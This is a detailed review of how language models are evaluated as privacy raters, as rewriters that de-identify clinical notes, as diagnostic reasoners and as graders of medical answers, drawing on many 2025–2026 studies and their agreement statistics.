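In one of Wu and colleagues' scenarios, Emily asks John for job-hunting tips, and the assistant answers on his behalf with news of a friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five users noticed that the reply didn't answer her. All five models rated it helpful in all five runs, on the grounds that it directly addressed the task.

The 25 ratings are weaker evidence than 25 independent ratings would be. Five came from each model, and different models learn from overlapping text with similar methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Pooling the ratings from all five models did no better on the privacy questions than using GPT-5 alone.

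A model's ratings can also be consistent because they don't depend on the text. Qwen-3, for example, chose "agree" in every scenario when asked whether the replies respected the user's personal preferences.

*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) interprets agreement between models more favourably. Two models that applied its written rules agreed with each other far more than people untrained in the rules did, and the paper credits the rules rather than the models' peculiarities. Clear rules probably do help, but habits shared by the models would produce the same pattern, so agreement alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Comparing a model with people is more informative. In one such check, the model and a human label differed on whether a violation had occurred in 5 of 289 outputs, but only about 2% of the outputs, or roughly six, contained a violation,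 so there were nearly as many disagreements as violations.

Models don't always agree with each other, either. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged whether an assistant had leaked something, and their agreement was only 0.35 (kappa). It rose to 0.66 after the researchers showed them people's judgements of the same case. Across the models tested, agreement with the researchers' own careful labels also rose, from 0.45 to 0.59.

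### Do the two studies conflict?

Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models can represent a general human view of privacy, while Wu and colleagues conclude that models can't accurately estimate how users see it. Their measurements differ less than these conclusions suggest. Agreement between people was similar in both studies (0.39 and 0.36), and the best model in Wu and colleagues' study matched the average user fairly well on privacy. At an agreement of 0.36, one user's judgments would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of five other users' judgments. GPT-5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 all did better than that on the privacy questions, although no model did on helpfulness.

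The studies' designs explain part of the remaining difference. An average of five people is noisier than an average of 50, which lowers any correlation with it. Tweets and mental-health confessions are also easy to tell apart, whereas every scenario in the second study involved private information and most of the replies were acceptable. Judging a reply requires the model to work out who is telling what to whom, which seems to be much harder for weak models. Mistral 7B reached an alpha of 0.56 with the average person on the 250 texts, but a correlation of only 0.07 on the privacy questions about replies.

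Mostly, though, the studies have different goals. Meisenbacher and colleagues want a substitute for the average reader, and a single score can be enough for that. Wu and colleagues want the models to reproduce the range of users' opinions, and a model that gives nearly the same answer every time cannot do that.

Some errors would count against a model under either target. In one scenario, all five users flagged credit card details as sensitive, but Mistral 7B's output was that the scenario contained no explicitly sensitive information such as financial data. To separate such errors from differences of opinion, an evaluator can sort the items by how much people agree on them. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with five PhD-level raters, and many models scored close to the maximum on the choices where all five agreed.

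### Turning the motivated intruder into a rule

A privacy officer has a narrower task than the average reader, because the law sets the criterion of whether someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) turns this criterion into a codebook, a set of written definitions and decision rules that both people and models can apply. The codebook is designed for office workers who want to send a question to an outside AI service without revealing anything confidential.

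The codebook covers personal data, special categories of data that European law protects more strictly (such as health and religion), and trade secrets and other sensitive information. For each, the rater decides whether the information is stated explicitly or can only be inferred from context. Personal data counts as contextual when a combination of details fits fewer than five people. The rater estimates how many people the details fit.

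If a text contains sensitive information, a model rewrites it in four steps. Applied to Kowalska's note, they might work like this:

1. *Triage.* Remove sensitive details that the task doesn't need, such as who drove her to the appointment.
2. *Substitution.* Replace names with consistent fictional ones, so that Anna Kowalska becomes Helen Marsh throughout.
3. *Generalisation.* Replace specific details with broader ones, so that "deputy head of the primary school in Port Ellery" becomes "a teacher in a coastal town".
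4. *Redaction.* Delete whatever would still narrow the description to fewer than five people, which might include the ferry.

The model then rereads the whole text in case the remaining details identify someone in combination.

Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to rewrite the texts and to detect sensitive information in them. To reduce random variation in detection, they ran it five times on each of 127 test prompts and took the majority answer. All five runs agreed in 95% of cases, and three runs would have given the same result as five in 99%. A human expert labelled the same prompts. The table shows the alpha between the model's majority answer and the expert on the original prompts, with the number of disagreements in brackets:

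| | Present at all | Explicit | Only from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 1.00 (0) | 0.96 (2) | 0.66 (14) |
| Special categories | 1.00 (0) | 0.68 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| Trade secrets and other | 0.91 (5) | 0.93 (4) | 0.50 (13) |

A second expert reviewed all 47 disagreements, which came from 29 prompts. In 42, the raters disagreed about which labels applied. Typically, both had found personal data in a text full of names and numbers, but the model had added that the other details could also identify the person. The remaining five concerned whether the text contained any sensitive information. The second expert sided with the model in three of these, including one where the first expert had overlooked an unpublished thesis topic, and with the first expert in two, including one where the model had classed ordinary student numbers as trade secrets.

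Most label conflicts are harmless for Grötzner and Tippe's purpose, because the prompt needs rewriting under either label. They matter more to a hospital that has already removed the names and only needs to know whether the remaining details identify the patient. Agreement on personal data was lowest on that question. The closest case in the study is a set of prompts from which the Presidio software had removed names and similar identifiers. Agreement on contextual personal data in those prompts was 0.73, with 10 disagreements. The audit covered only disagreements, so it could not reveal anything that the model and the first expert had both missed.

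Even with the codebook, experts could not agree on every case. One rewritten prompt still described a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular publication history. The experts disagreed about whether this description fit one person or more than five.

### Simpler rules and higher agreement

Agreement can be higher when the rater only has to check whether a text reveals a known secret, which is closer to grading against an answer key than to giving an opinion. In *MuPPET* (2026), a model and a human checked 103 outputs this way and agreed with kappas between 0.87 and 0.92.

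Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVACYBENCH*, gave AI assistants access to invented users' messages and had another model try to get the assistants to reveal secrets. A panel of three models decided by majority vote whether an assistant had leaked a secret, counting only complete and explicit disclosures. One person checked 100 conversations and agreed with the panel on 93.

A useful baseline for that figure is a judge that never reports a leak. By the panel's count, assistants leaked secrets in 15.8% of conversations, or 5.1% when they were instructed to protect them, so such a judge would have agreed with the panel about 84% and 95% of the time, respectively. In all seven disagreements, the assistant had revealed part of a secret, and the panel called it a leak but the human did not. If the 100 conversations were typical, the panel would have flagged about ten, so most of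 its flags could have been false alarms under the benchmark's own rule.

The rule itself, counting only complete leaks, would be wrong for a hospital. A text that reveals only the ferry and the twin sister may still disclose enough to identify Kowalska. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had reason to use the rule, since they wanted to measure the worst failures, but a hospital would want the panel's seven "errors" flagged.

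### Usefulness, order and an orphaned error code

Grötzner and Tippe also needed to know whether a rewritten prompt still produced a useful answer. They had Gemini compare the answers to the original and rewritten prompts, then checked its judgements against a human expert's. For prompts treated with Presidio, their agreement on whether an answer had lost critical information had an alpha of 0.66 when Gemini saw the answer to the original prompt first, and 0.78 when it saw the same answers in reverse order.

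For prompts rewritten by the model, the order made little difference, but agreement was low both ways (0.60 and 0.62). Agreement on whether one answer was much more helpful stayed at about 0.81 throughout. Averaging both orders might have reduced the order effect. Grötzner and Tippe still dropped the model as a rater of usefulness, because they wanted to know whether the user's problem had been solved and suspected that a model would give high ratings to answers that only looked complete. Two people rated every pair of answers instead, and a third resolved their disagreements. This was sensible, given the low agreement on lost information.

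In one prompt, a user couldn't activate a program called PhotoMaster Pro X and quoted the error code ACT_005. The rewriting model changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate" to protect confidential information but left the code alone. The code has a meaning only in the original program, so the outside AI service couldn't diagnose the fault and could give only generic advice.

Medical details can depend on each other in the same way. A blood level of 1.8 mmol/L suggests poisoning if the drug is lithium. If a rewrite changes "lithium" to "a mood stabiliser" but keeps the number, the reader can no longer interpret the result. A privacy rating would not measure this loss and might even improve.

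Grötzner and Tippe warn that their approach may not suit patient records, where the acceptable rate of leaks is effectively zero. It also needs a capable model. The small models they ran on an ordinary graphics card, which would be the easiest for a hospital to run itself, agreed with the expert no better than chance on contextual health information and other special categories.

### Choosing whose judgement to imitate

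The public's view is the easiest for a model to imitate, because large models track the average rating fairly well. It could help a hospital decide which kinds of document need the most careful handling. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release an individual note, because the average reader has never met Kowalska and won't know that only one deputy head was on the ferry.

The data subject, the person a text describes, may care about something else. Kowalska might not mind if strangers read about her nightmares but be horrified if her pupils' parents did. Models are poor at predicting such personal views. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models saw up to eight of a person's earlier judgements of AI replies and predicted others. With eight examples, they were right only about half the time, roughly four percentage points better than in a control that mismatched people. The replies were rated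 for harmlessness and helpfulness, not privacy, but there is little reason to expect preferences about privacy to be easier to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models trained to predict individual raters do best for people with popular opinions. Predictions would therefore be worst for patients with unusual reasons for secrecy. The hospital can instead ask patients what they want kept private when it seeks their consent.

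When a hospital decides whether to release a note, the model should imitate the privacy officer's judgement, because the officer applies a stated rule and has to justify the result. The hospital should have several officers rate the same notes under that rule and name the details that worry them, then require the model to do the same. Anyone can then check whether the model noticed the ferry, which a score of 3 alone would not reveal. If the officers can't agree how many people a description fits, the hospital should try to identify the patient before it releases the note.

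## Testing whether a text still supports the diagnosis

To check whether a rewritten note still supports the diagnosis, the hospital can give it to a diagnostic reasoner and see whether the model's diagnosis matches the one in the patient's record. A correct answer suggests that the note kept the necessary information, but a wrong answer may mean either that rewriting damaged the note or that the model lacks diagnostic skill.

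To separate these two explanations, the model should also diagnose the original note in a separate session. Each case then has one of four outcomes:

| From the original | From the altered text | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The necessary information survived |
| Right | Wrong | The rewriting removed or distorted something, or the model's answers vary by chance |
| Wrong | Right | Luck, or the rewriting made the case more typical than it was |
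| Wrong | Wrong | The model can't diagnose this case, so the result is uninformative |

Repeated runs help to rule out chance. If a model names the disease in 18 of 20 runs on the original text and 9 of 20 on the altered text, the alteration has probably weakened the text's support for the diagnosis. A single run on each would show a loss only about half the time.

The first row is reassuring only if the model worked from the text and not from memory, needs the same evidence as a clinician, and was scored in a way that picks up clinically important differences. The diagnosis must also be a fair guide to the rest of the clinical content.

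### How well models diagnose psychiatric cases

*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 106 vignettes from the casebook that Lim and Kim used. With a simple prompt, the models found 75–82% of the book's diagnoses on average, and 53–76% of the diagnoses they gave were in the book. A second prompt had the model compare its diagnoses in pairs and drop either one if the other was a better explanation. This raised the share of the models' diagnoses that were in the book to 63–78%, without significantly changing the share of the book's diagnoses that they found.

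These models missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the diagnoses in the undamaged text, so they could not have revealed any damage for those diagnoses. Newer models may do better, but changing models may not help much with the hardest cases, since most of the variation in how many diagnoses the models found came from differences between the vignettes.

Real notes are probably harder to diagnose from than vignettes, because a vignette written for teaching usually contains the facts a reader needs. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a scoping review, found generally good performance in seven studies that used vignettes. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, of which 13 used vignettes, 14 used existing data, and only two collected new data from patients.

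A text's style can also affect the score. *MentalBench* (2026), a test built from 24,750 synthetic psychiatric cases, found that models did much worse with a patient's fragmented, colloquial account of the evidence than with an organised summary. Rewriting a chart as a story could therefore lower the score even if it keeps every fact. To measure this effect, the evaluator can change only the style of some notes, have a clinician confirm that the facts are the same, and run the test on both versions.

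### When the model remembers the case

The model's memory of a published case can bias the comparison in either direction. If the model recognises the case in both versions, it can diagnose it from memory, which hides any damage done by the rewriting. If it recognises only the original, the rewriting looks more harmful than it is.

Sarma and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model the start of a vignette, or its first half, and asking for the next two or three sentences exactly as printed. No model reproduced a sentence, so word-for-word memorisation is unlikely, but a model could still remember the diagnosis without being able to recite the text. They also didn't test GPT-5, so the result is only weak evidence about Lim and Kim's study.

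A more direct check is to compare older cases with ones published after the model's training data ends. *MedReaMM* (2026), a test of models that read text and medical images, found no notable drop in performance on case reports from 2025, which it assumed the models had not seen. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer cases separately for each model, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Across 17 combinations of model and settings, the correct diagnosis appeared 0.8 percentage points more often for the newer cases, whereas models relying on memory should have done better on the older ones.

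However, that average hides a difference between two model families whose training data ended in the same month. All four versions of Gemini 3 scored 4 to 7 points higher on the newer cases than on the older ones, while all four versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 to 9 points lower. The 31 older and 30 newer cases were the same for both families, so the newer ones can't simply have been harder. Sonnet may have memorized some of the older cases.

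Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on older cases, but their own table marks two of Sonnet's four drops on newer cases as significant. The table's p-values are close to those obtained by treating all 20 runs of a case as independent, which overstates the certainty. With only about 30 cases in each group, the study can't establish that Sonnet relied on memory or rule out a moderate effect in the other models.

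The safest remedy is to use unpublished cases, and hospitals have many. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tested models on 9,923 inpatient records. The test records must not include any that the hospital used to train the model. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tracked a model as it trained on clinical records. Between the seventh and tenth passes through the data, the share of text it had memorised rose from 7.5% to 11.6%, while its accuracy on new patients fell.

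The text may also contain the answer. Lopez and colleagues attached a clinician's list of possible diagnoses to each case and told the models to do their own analysis. The models named the correct diagnosis 20 points more often on average when the list included it, and 5 points less often when the list left it out.

A rewriting system can introduce the same kind of hint. In Anonpsy, the diagnoses in the graph came directly from the book's answer key, and the system grouped the symptoms by diagnosis when it wrote the new history. Lim and Kim did not give the plain rewriting method this key. A system given the answer could name the disease or make the patient a more typical example of it, so an evaluator could still reach the diagnosis even if the rewrite had lost the patient's own evidence for it. The evaluator should therefore remove the names of diagnoses from both versions before the test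 and check the remaining symptoms against the original.

### When the model fills a gap

If a rewrite of Anna Kowalska's note omits the date the ferry ran aground, a psychiatrist can't choose between acute stress disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, and would ask for the date. A model that has to give a diagnosis may pick one anyway. If it happens to pick the right one, the hospital will wrongly conclude that the rewrite still supports the diagnosis.

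Some evidence suggests that models behave this way. One of Sarma and colleagues' vignettes described a person with no psychiatric diagnosis, and every model gave at least one diagnosis. But the error was partly due to the prompt, which stated that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses.

Models can be more cautious than clinicians when "not assessable" is an allowed answer. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models and 108 early-career clinicians assessed three simulated interviews using a 100-item symptom list. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while the models answered "not assessable" more often, partly because they had only transcripts and the clinicians had video. But even on items that can be assessed from a transcript, the models chose "not assessable" 19.4% of the time, compared with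 11.4% for the clinicians.

A diagnostic reasoner should therefore be allowed to answer that the text doesn't settle the diagnosis, and it should list the facts it would need. The evaluator can then test whether it gives that answer only when it should. *MentalBench* does this with pairs of disorders that share symptoms. For example, to distinguish schizoaffective disorder from major depression with psychosis, a psychiatrist needs to know whether the psychotic symptoms lasted at least two weeks without a mood episode. In 6,525 cases, the deciding fact is missing and the correct answer is both diagnoses. In another 13,050, the fact is present and only one diagnosis is correct. Models often failed to distinguish the two kinds of case.

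### When the score depends on names

Soft-F1 requires a rule for deciding when two names refer to the same disorder. Lim and Kim use "greedy" matching, in which the software pairs the most similar names first, sets them aside and moves on to the rest. The result can depend heavily on whether specifiers count towards a match.

Take an invented patient with two diagnoses in the answer key: "major depressive disorder, severe, with psychotic features" and "alcohol use disorder, moderate". He believes, wrongly, that he has bankrupted his family. The rewriting deletes this delusion. The model gives three diagnoses for each version:

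| Version | Model's diagnoses | F1 with specifiers | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Major depressive disorder, severe, with psychotic features; alcohol use disorder, moderate; generalised anxiety disorder | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Altered | Major depressive disorder, severe; alcohol use disorder, moderate; generalised anxiety disorder | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For the original, two of the model's three diagnoses are right (*P* = 2/3) and it has found both of the true ones (*R* = 1), so

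F1 = 2 × 2/3 × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

If the names must match in full, only the alcohol diagnosis matches for the altered text, so *P* = 1/3, *R* = 1/2 and F1 = 0.4. Without specifiers, both true diagnoses match and F1 returns to 0.8.

Scoring the disorders without specifiers and separately checking the few specifiers that would change treatment is better than keeping every specifier. If every specifier counted, the score would also fall to 0.4 when the model kept the psychotic features but left out the word "moderate". Lim and Kim kept specifiers when they scored the psychiatrists' answers but removed them when they scored GPT-5's, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

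If the rewriting had also deleted the worries that led the model to add the third diagnosis, an anxiety disorder, the altered text would score 1.0 without specifiers, higher than the original. This could easily happen, because Sarma and colleagues' models gave between 1.7 and 2.4 diagnoses per vignette with the simple prompt, compared with 1.5 in the book. Reporting *P* and *R* separately would show that the improvement came from fewer wrong diagnoses.

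A similar question is whether a broader category should count as a match. When Lopez and colleagues measured how far models repeated a clinician's ideas, they counted "large-vessel vasculitis" as a match for Takayasu arteritis, one of its subtypes. In their rules for judging a model's final diagnosis, they warned against treating a category and its subtypes as the same. Both choices are defensible, but a test of lost information needs the stricter one, since a text may have lost the details that identify the subtype.

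### Damaging the text on purpose

An evaluator can measure how much damage the test misses by deliberately removing diagnostic information from some cases. A clinician picks cases that the model diagnoses correctly and deletes one fact from each, so that the diagnosis no longer follows. The clinician has to choose that fact carefully. Major depression requires five of nine symptoms, for example, so deleting one symptom from the description of a patient who has seven should not change the diagnosis. The clinician also makes a second version of each case by deleting something of similar length but no diagnostic importance.

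Suppose the model correctly diagnoses 50 original texts. It changes its diagnosis or reports a gap in 20 of them after a clinician deletes important details, and in none after the clinician deletes unimportant ones. The test has detected 40% of the damage. If the model can no longer correctly diagnose 4 of the 50 texts after a method rewrites them, about 10 texts could actually be damaged, assuming the method's damage is as hard to detect as the clinician's.

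Lim and Kim's ablation study was an accidental version of this control. GPT-5's score fell when the rewriting order changed, which suggests that the model can respond to damage to clinical facts. But Lim and Kim don't report which facts were damaged, so nobody can calculate how much GPT-5 missed.

Another control is to give the model only the patient's age, sex, occupation and reason for the visit. Any correct diagnosis must then come from memory, luck or knowing which disorders are common. If the model is right for 30% of these fragments and 70% of the full original notes, only the 40-point difference depends on the rest of the note. If rewriting the notes lowers accuracy by 8 points, it removes a fifth of that difference.

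Lopez and colleagues began with 78 cases and excluded 17, mostly because the opening description lacked facts needed to reach the diagnosis. An evaluator could use the cases that lacked those facts for this control, since a model that confidently names the correct disease in one of them is probably giving a memorized answer or a guess.

Finally, clinicians should read a sample of the same texts, including the deliberately damaged ones, without knowing which is which. Each clinician should see only one version of a case. If a clinician can't make the diagnosis because a fact is missing, but the model still makes it, the model has filled the gap. These readings also show whether the test is good enough to support a claim that rewriting does no harm. That claim requires an equivalence margin chosen in advance.

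### When the diagnosis survives but other information is lost

Even a perfect diagnostic test covers only part of what a note contains. A text can still support a diagnosis of depression after the list of drugs that failed is removed, but a researcher may want to study that list.

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined how much clinical information de-identification software removes by mistake. They used 204 Canadian rheumatology referral letters and 2,000 discharge summaries from an American hospital. From each collection, they took 500 words that each of three systems had wrongly removed or changed. A computer scientist and a physician decided which of these errors altered clinically relevant information, and physicians then rated how serious the loss was.

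Between 3% and 18% of the errors in the letters altered relevant information, compared with 50% to 89% in the discharge summaries. Depending on the system and the collection, physicians considered 68% to 87% of these alterations serious, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment.

A system with a lower percentage of errors that were harmful could still do more harm overall, because the systems made very different numbers of errors. Llama 3.3, a language model, had the highest percentage in the letters (18%) but wrongly removed only 2,404 words. A combination of two older tools, ClinicalBERT and Presidio, had the lowest (3%) but wrongly removed 29,609. That works out to about 430 harmful errors for Llama and 830 for the combination.

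Aghakasiri and colleagues then tested an existing automatic measure of lost information. It uses a small language model to predict diagnosis codes from the note before and after de-identification, and calculates how much the two sets of codes overlap. This is a version of the diagnostic test that uses codes instead of a written diagnosis.

To check this measure, they had people compare 40 notes with their de-identified versions sentence by sentence, labelling 6,720 sentences. They used 20 of the notes, all letters, to develop an alternative measure, and tested both measures on the other 10 letters and 10 discharge summaries. For the alternative, they gave Llama 3.3 short matching passages from the two versions and asked whether any clinically meaningful information had changed.

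| Measure | Correlation with human labels, letters | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of predicted diagnosis codes | −0.34 | 0.04 |
| Direct comparison by a language model | 0.78 | 0.40 |

On the letters, the code-based measure tended to give better scores to texts that had lost more information. With so few notes, the exact correlations are uncertain. The small model that predicts the codes is also much weaker than a frontier model, which might well do better. But a better model wouldn't fix the underlying problem, which is that changing a patient's history, family situation or employment usually doesn't change the diagnosis codes.

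The direct comparison is more promising but still unreliable for individual passages. During development, it missed 29% to 46% of the harmful changes in the letters. In discharge summaries that Llama had de-identified, it found 8 of 10 harmful changes but raised 64 false alarms. A hospital could use it alongside the diagnostic test to select passages for a clinician to read.

### A model in place of the physician

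In *From Patient Burdens to User Agency*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that removes personal details from online medical consultations before they leave the patient's device. To test whether a doctor could still make a diagnosis from the messages, they had a large model, qwen-max, play a physician. They gave it only the anonymised conversation, and it scored from 0 to 100 whether enough information remained for a diagnosis. They considered it infeasible to recruit physicians with expertise in all the diseases involved.

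The average scores ranged from 68 to 95, depending on the collection of conversations and the model that removed the details. They are hard to interpret because the paper reports no scores for the original conversations. A score of 70 could mean that the model had removed vital information or that the patient had never provided it. The model that did the scoring also gave an opinion instead of a diagnosis, so there was no answer to check.

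One of the experimenters compared the model's judgements with their own on 50 records and found good agreement (kappa 0.81). That check covered only whether the tool had correctly identified personal details, and nobody checked the diagnosis scores.

Recruiting a specialist for every disease may have been impractical, but a smaller check was feasible. One of the three collections covers only ten diseases, so a physician familiar with them could have read 50 of its conversations before and after anonymisation and identified those that no longer contained enough information for a diagnosis.

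## Grading diagnoses and clinical reasoning

A hospital can't use a diagnostic model's answers until someone has compared them with the correct ones. In a test with hundreds of cases, another model usually makes the comparison. Researchers also use these graders for harder tasks, such as rating whether a diagnostic model's advice is safe. The graders' agreement with physicians ranges from perfect to none, largely because some tasks require much more judgment than others.

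Take a diagnostic system that has read Anna Kowalska's note and written a report. A grader might have to answer any of these questions about it:

| Task | Question | What the grader must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a diagnosis | Does "acute stress reaction" deserve credit if the reference answer is "acute stress disorder"? | Knowledge of synonyms and near-synonyms |
| Checking a criterion | Does the report point out that the accident happened less than a month before the visit? | A view of what counts as pointing it out |
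| Assessing a list of possible diagnoses | Does the list contain the right alternatives in a sensible order? | A view of which alternatives matter |
| Rating reasoning or safety | How safe would it be to follow the report, from 1 to 5? | A view of what could go wrong and how bad it would be |

Tasks lower in the table need more judgement, and agreement on them tends to be lower, both among physicians and between physicians and models.

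### Matching a diagnosis to a known answer

Language models grade diagnoses best when they only have to decide whether a diagnosis matches a reference answer. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a system that orders tests and then makes a diagnosis, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each diagnosis matched the reference answer. To check GPT-4o's judgments, they recruited 12 physicians, each with more than ten years of experience. Three physicians judged each of 100 randomly chosen diagnoses, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct. GPT-4o agreed with the majority in all 100 cases. Individual physicians agreed with it 92.67% of the time on average, even though each physician's own vote counted towards the majority.

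Even this task involves some judgement. When three people answer yes or no, at most one can be in the minority, so the physicians' average of 92.67% means that they split on 22 of the 100 diagnoses. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model avoids the inconsistency and fatigue of human raters. But physicians in one of the three rating positions cast 18 of the 22 minority votes, which looks more like one or two people applying a different standard than like inconsistency or fatigue. A perfect score on 100 items is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and a random sample may contain few near misses.

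Lopez and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for seven mostly clerical tasks in their study of how clinicians' suggestions influence models. It extracted diagnoses from the models' replies, found the position of the correct diagnosis on each list, and determined whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. One clinician checked 200 or 500 items per task, and the F1 scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Spotting repeated suggestions was the hardest task, and about 5% of the repeats GPT-5.1 reported were false positives. Because only one clinician checked the items, the study could not measure how often experts agree with each other on these tasks, but agreement would probably be high on such simple questions.

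A model can find that the correct diagnosis is third on a list just by matching names, without assessing whether third is a reasonable place for it.

Matching gets harder when the grader has to distinguish degrees of similarity. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared rates of agreement with experts for 13 of them. The rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. The lowest came from a matching task in which GPT-5.2 had to label links between biomedical terms as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. The earlier example of "large-vessel vasculitis" and Takayasu arteritis raised the same problem, because the second is a subtype of the first.

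The choice of test items matters just as much. In another study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.78 on ordinary concepts but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered. In a study of predicted diagnosis codes, graders confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled past conditions. These errors made the system look better than it was.

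A hospital should therefore test a matching grader mainly on answers that are nearly right. For Kowalska's note, these would include "post-traumatic stress disorder", which is wrong only because too little time has passed since the accident, and "adjustment disorder", which a clinician might consider and then rule out. A grader that marks these correctly will also mark an obviously wrong answer such as "appendicitis" correctly.

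### Checking a list of criteria

Many tests of medical AI now use criteria that physicians write for each case. The grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. In Qiu and colleagues' test, for instance, the most heavily weighted criteria for a patient with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy concerned emergency resuscitation and notifying the surgical team.

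The same panel of physicians checked 100 of these verdicts. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 96% of them, while individual physicians agreed with the majority on 85% on average. By the same arithmetic as before, the physicians split on 45 of the 100 criteria, about twice as often as on diagnoses, because they can differ over what a report implies. If a report recommends sending the patient to an operating theatre at once, one physician may infer that somebody will tell the surgeons, while another may want that written down.

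GPT-4o did less well at counting how many of the recommended tests appeared in the reference list. On average, its count differed from the physicians' median by 0.25, while individual physicians' counts differed by 0.15.

The largest comparison of graders on criteria is in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), which describes a medical assistant that runs offline on the phones of nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. To choose a grader for the assistant, Ren ran five models on 6,853 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Physicians had already decided whether the answer in each item met a criterion. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed, and its last two columns are calculated from Ren's percentages.

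| Grader | Overall agreement | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when they said "not met" | Average of the two | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% | 0.48 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% | 0.42 |
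| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% | 0.32 |

Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement with physicians, and GPT-5 has the lowest. But a program that always answers "met" beats three of the five models on this measure, because most answers meet their criteria. Maverick approved more than half of the answers that physicians had failed. GPT-5 was too strict, answering "met" nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians, who did so 77% of the time across all the items.

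Kappa is also inconclusive, because it is highest for the two lenient models. A grader's kappa falls when its rate of "met" differs from the physicians', even if it is good at telling which answers are better. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are equally good at this by the average of the two middle columns, and differ only in how readily they answer "met".

Which grader is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. Of 1,000 criteria with the same mix, about 148 would be unmet. Maverick would approve 82 of these and wrongly fail 32 that were met. GPT-5 would approve 27 but wrongly fail 255. If a clinician reviews everything the grader fails, GPT-5 would miss a third as many problems as Maverick but create eight times as much unnecessary reading. If the hospital only wants an average score for a report, Maverick would score the system too high and GPT-5 would score it too low.

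Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can run on their own computers and whose rate of "met" was closest to the physicians' (3.8 points below). This is a reasonable choice for reporting averages. Ren also writes that moving to stronger commercial models only makes calibration worse. That is true of these uncorrected scores, but it doesn't mean GPT-5 is worse at judging individual answers, and a hospital with some physicians' ratings can use them to correct for how strictly the model grades.

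Physicians sometimes decline to give a verdict, but language models rarely do. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared nine models with physicians as graders, and the strongest came close to the agreement among the physicians. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations, and two of the strongest never did. A hospital that plans to send difficult cases to a clinician therefore can't rely on the model to identify them. It could instead send every case on which two different models disagree, although that would miss the errors they share.

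### Rating lists, reasoning and safety

The most detailed evidence on open-ended ratings comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten AI models with the ward doctors at a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases with full access to the records. Each pair agreed on a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and the reasoning behind them, then scored one AI model's answer from 1 to 5 on the four qualities in the table below.

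Scoring every answer from every model would have required more than 10,000 ratings, so Bassett and colleagues used a *jury*, a group of graders whose scores are averaged. The jury was Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also had a second panel of specialists re-score 30 of the answers to see how well people would do the same job. Neither the jury nor the second panel saw the patients' records.

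| Quality | Rank correlation with first panel: jury | Second panel | Weighted kappa with first panel: jury | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Bassett and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with the specialists better than other specialists do. The rank correlations support that conclusion, but the second panel's figures are very uncertain because they come from only 30 answers. For diagnosis, the panel's correlation is 0.40, with a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.66. The jury's is 0.68, based on 300 answers, with a much narrower range of about 0.61 to 0.74. The jury also has the advantage of averaging three sets of scores.

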